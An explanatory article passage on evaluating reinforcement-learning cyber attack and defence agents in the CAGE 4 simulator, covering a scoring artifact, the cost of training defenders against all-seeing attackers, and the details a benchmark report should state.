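Rice and colleagues describe how a defence team's score in CAGE 4 can fall without any change in what happens in the network. Some actions take several steps, and the simulator discards any new order given to a defence agent that is still busy. If the discarded order was to restore a machine, the defence team still loses a point. H-MARL Expert normally checks whether its agents are busy. When Rice and colleagues switched that check off, the defence carried out the same actions as before in all 100 episodes, but its score fell from −136.43 to −282.41.

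An attacker scored by the negative of the defender's reward would appear to have done twice as much damage, which is another reason to count what the attacker achieved instead. The evaluator can look for faults that help the attacker itself by repeating a few pairings in a corrected simulator, such as the one Emerson and colleagues released, or on a cyber range with virtual machines. If an attacker's lead disappears there, it came from the original simulator.

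### The price of preparing for the worst case

Galinkin and colleagues found that training an agent for its worst case can backfire, again on the defence side. In a simulated network of 50 machines, they trained one defender against an attacker that could see only the machines it controlled and their neighbours, and another against an attacker that saw everything the defender saw. Each defender trained for 3,000 episodes and then played 500 test episodes in each setting.

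The defender prepared for the all-seeing attacker did worse on average. It spent 41.9% of its actions restoring machines, the most heavily penalized action, compared with 33.4% for the other defender. Galinkin and colleagues use "the price of pessimism" to mean the performance lost by assuming that an attacker knows more than it does.

Part of that disadvantage may come from poor training. The all-seeing attacker quickly learned to win, and the defender learned to lose by less rather than to stop it. Training for up to 10,000 episodes made the defender's test results worse. The study is therefore stronger evidence against training only with an overwhelming opponent than against worst-case strategies as such.

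Even a perfect worst-case strategy can score well below a specialist when one defender is common. In the invented matrix, the equilibrium mixture scores 0.505 against every defender, while the attacker trained on A scores 0.90 against A. If 80% of real networks used defender A and the rest were split evenly between B and C, that attacker would average 0.785. Lanctot and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in experiments with a small poker game, where an established method ended up less exploitable than their methods but won less against fixed opponents.

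An evaluator should measure both an attacker's average score over a realistic range of defenders and its lowest score against any one of them, because the two measure different things. For training, a mixture of weak and strong defenders is a reasonable compromise. Lanctot and colleagues warn that the double oracle method can itself produce overfitted policies, because each new policy trains only against the opponents in the current equilibrium. They counter this by giving every policy in the pool some chance of being the opponent.

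### What a report should state

Rice and colleagues argue that two CAGE 4 scores are comparable only if the reader knows four things about each: which saved agent and code produced it, how the runs were sampled and how much their results varied, what the score measures and in which scenario, and which attacker the defender faced. They checked five published tables, and none includes all four.

These omissions can change a conclusion. One table compares two new defenders, which scored −131.6 and −146.2, with the learned-master version of Singh and colleagues' defence, which scored −181.62. The version with a hand-written master had scored −129.53, better than both new defenders. The symbol ± also has different meanings in different tables. *Trident* gives ±1.42 for KEEP, the spread between three averages of 500 episodes each, while other tables give the spread between single episodes, which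 is many times larger.

A report on an attack agent also has to show how well the agent could have known its defender.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| The defender's rules | The script, its version and all its settings, or the exact saved copy of a learned defender and how it chooses its actions |
| Prior exposure | Training episodes and tuning runs against this defender, and whether the developers or the model could have read its code |
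| Attempts | The attempt budget, the limit on each attempt, and whether the score is an average or the best result |
| Resets | What returns to its starting state, whether the agent keeps notes, and whether the defender repeats the same random choices |
| First-attempt score | The success rate without earlier tries, with the number of runs and the definition of success |
| Held-out score | The same measure against defenders chosen before the test, with a reference attacker's scores |

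A report can include most of this information in a few sentences. For example, an invented report might state that developers tuned an agent in 40 runs against CybORG's Restore script with default settings, that each test run lasted 500 steps, and that a reset erased the agent's notes and changed the random seed. On its first attempt, the tuned agent took the critical server in 42 of 100 runs against Restore and in 25 of 100 against a held-out script that restores machines at random. An untuned copy took it in 24 of 100 runs against Restore and 26 of 100 against the held-out script. Readers can then see that tuning added 18 percentage points against Restore and had no measurable effect against the held-out script.
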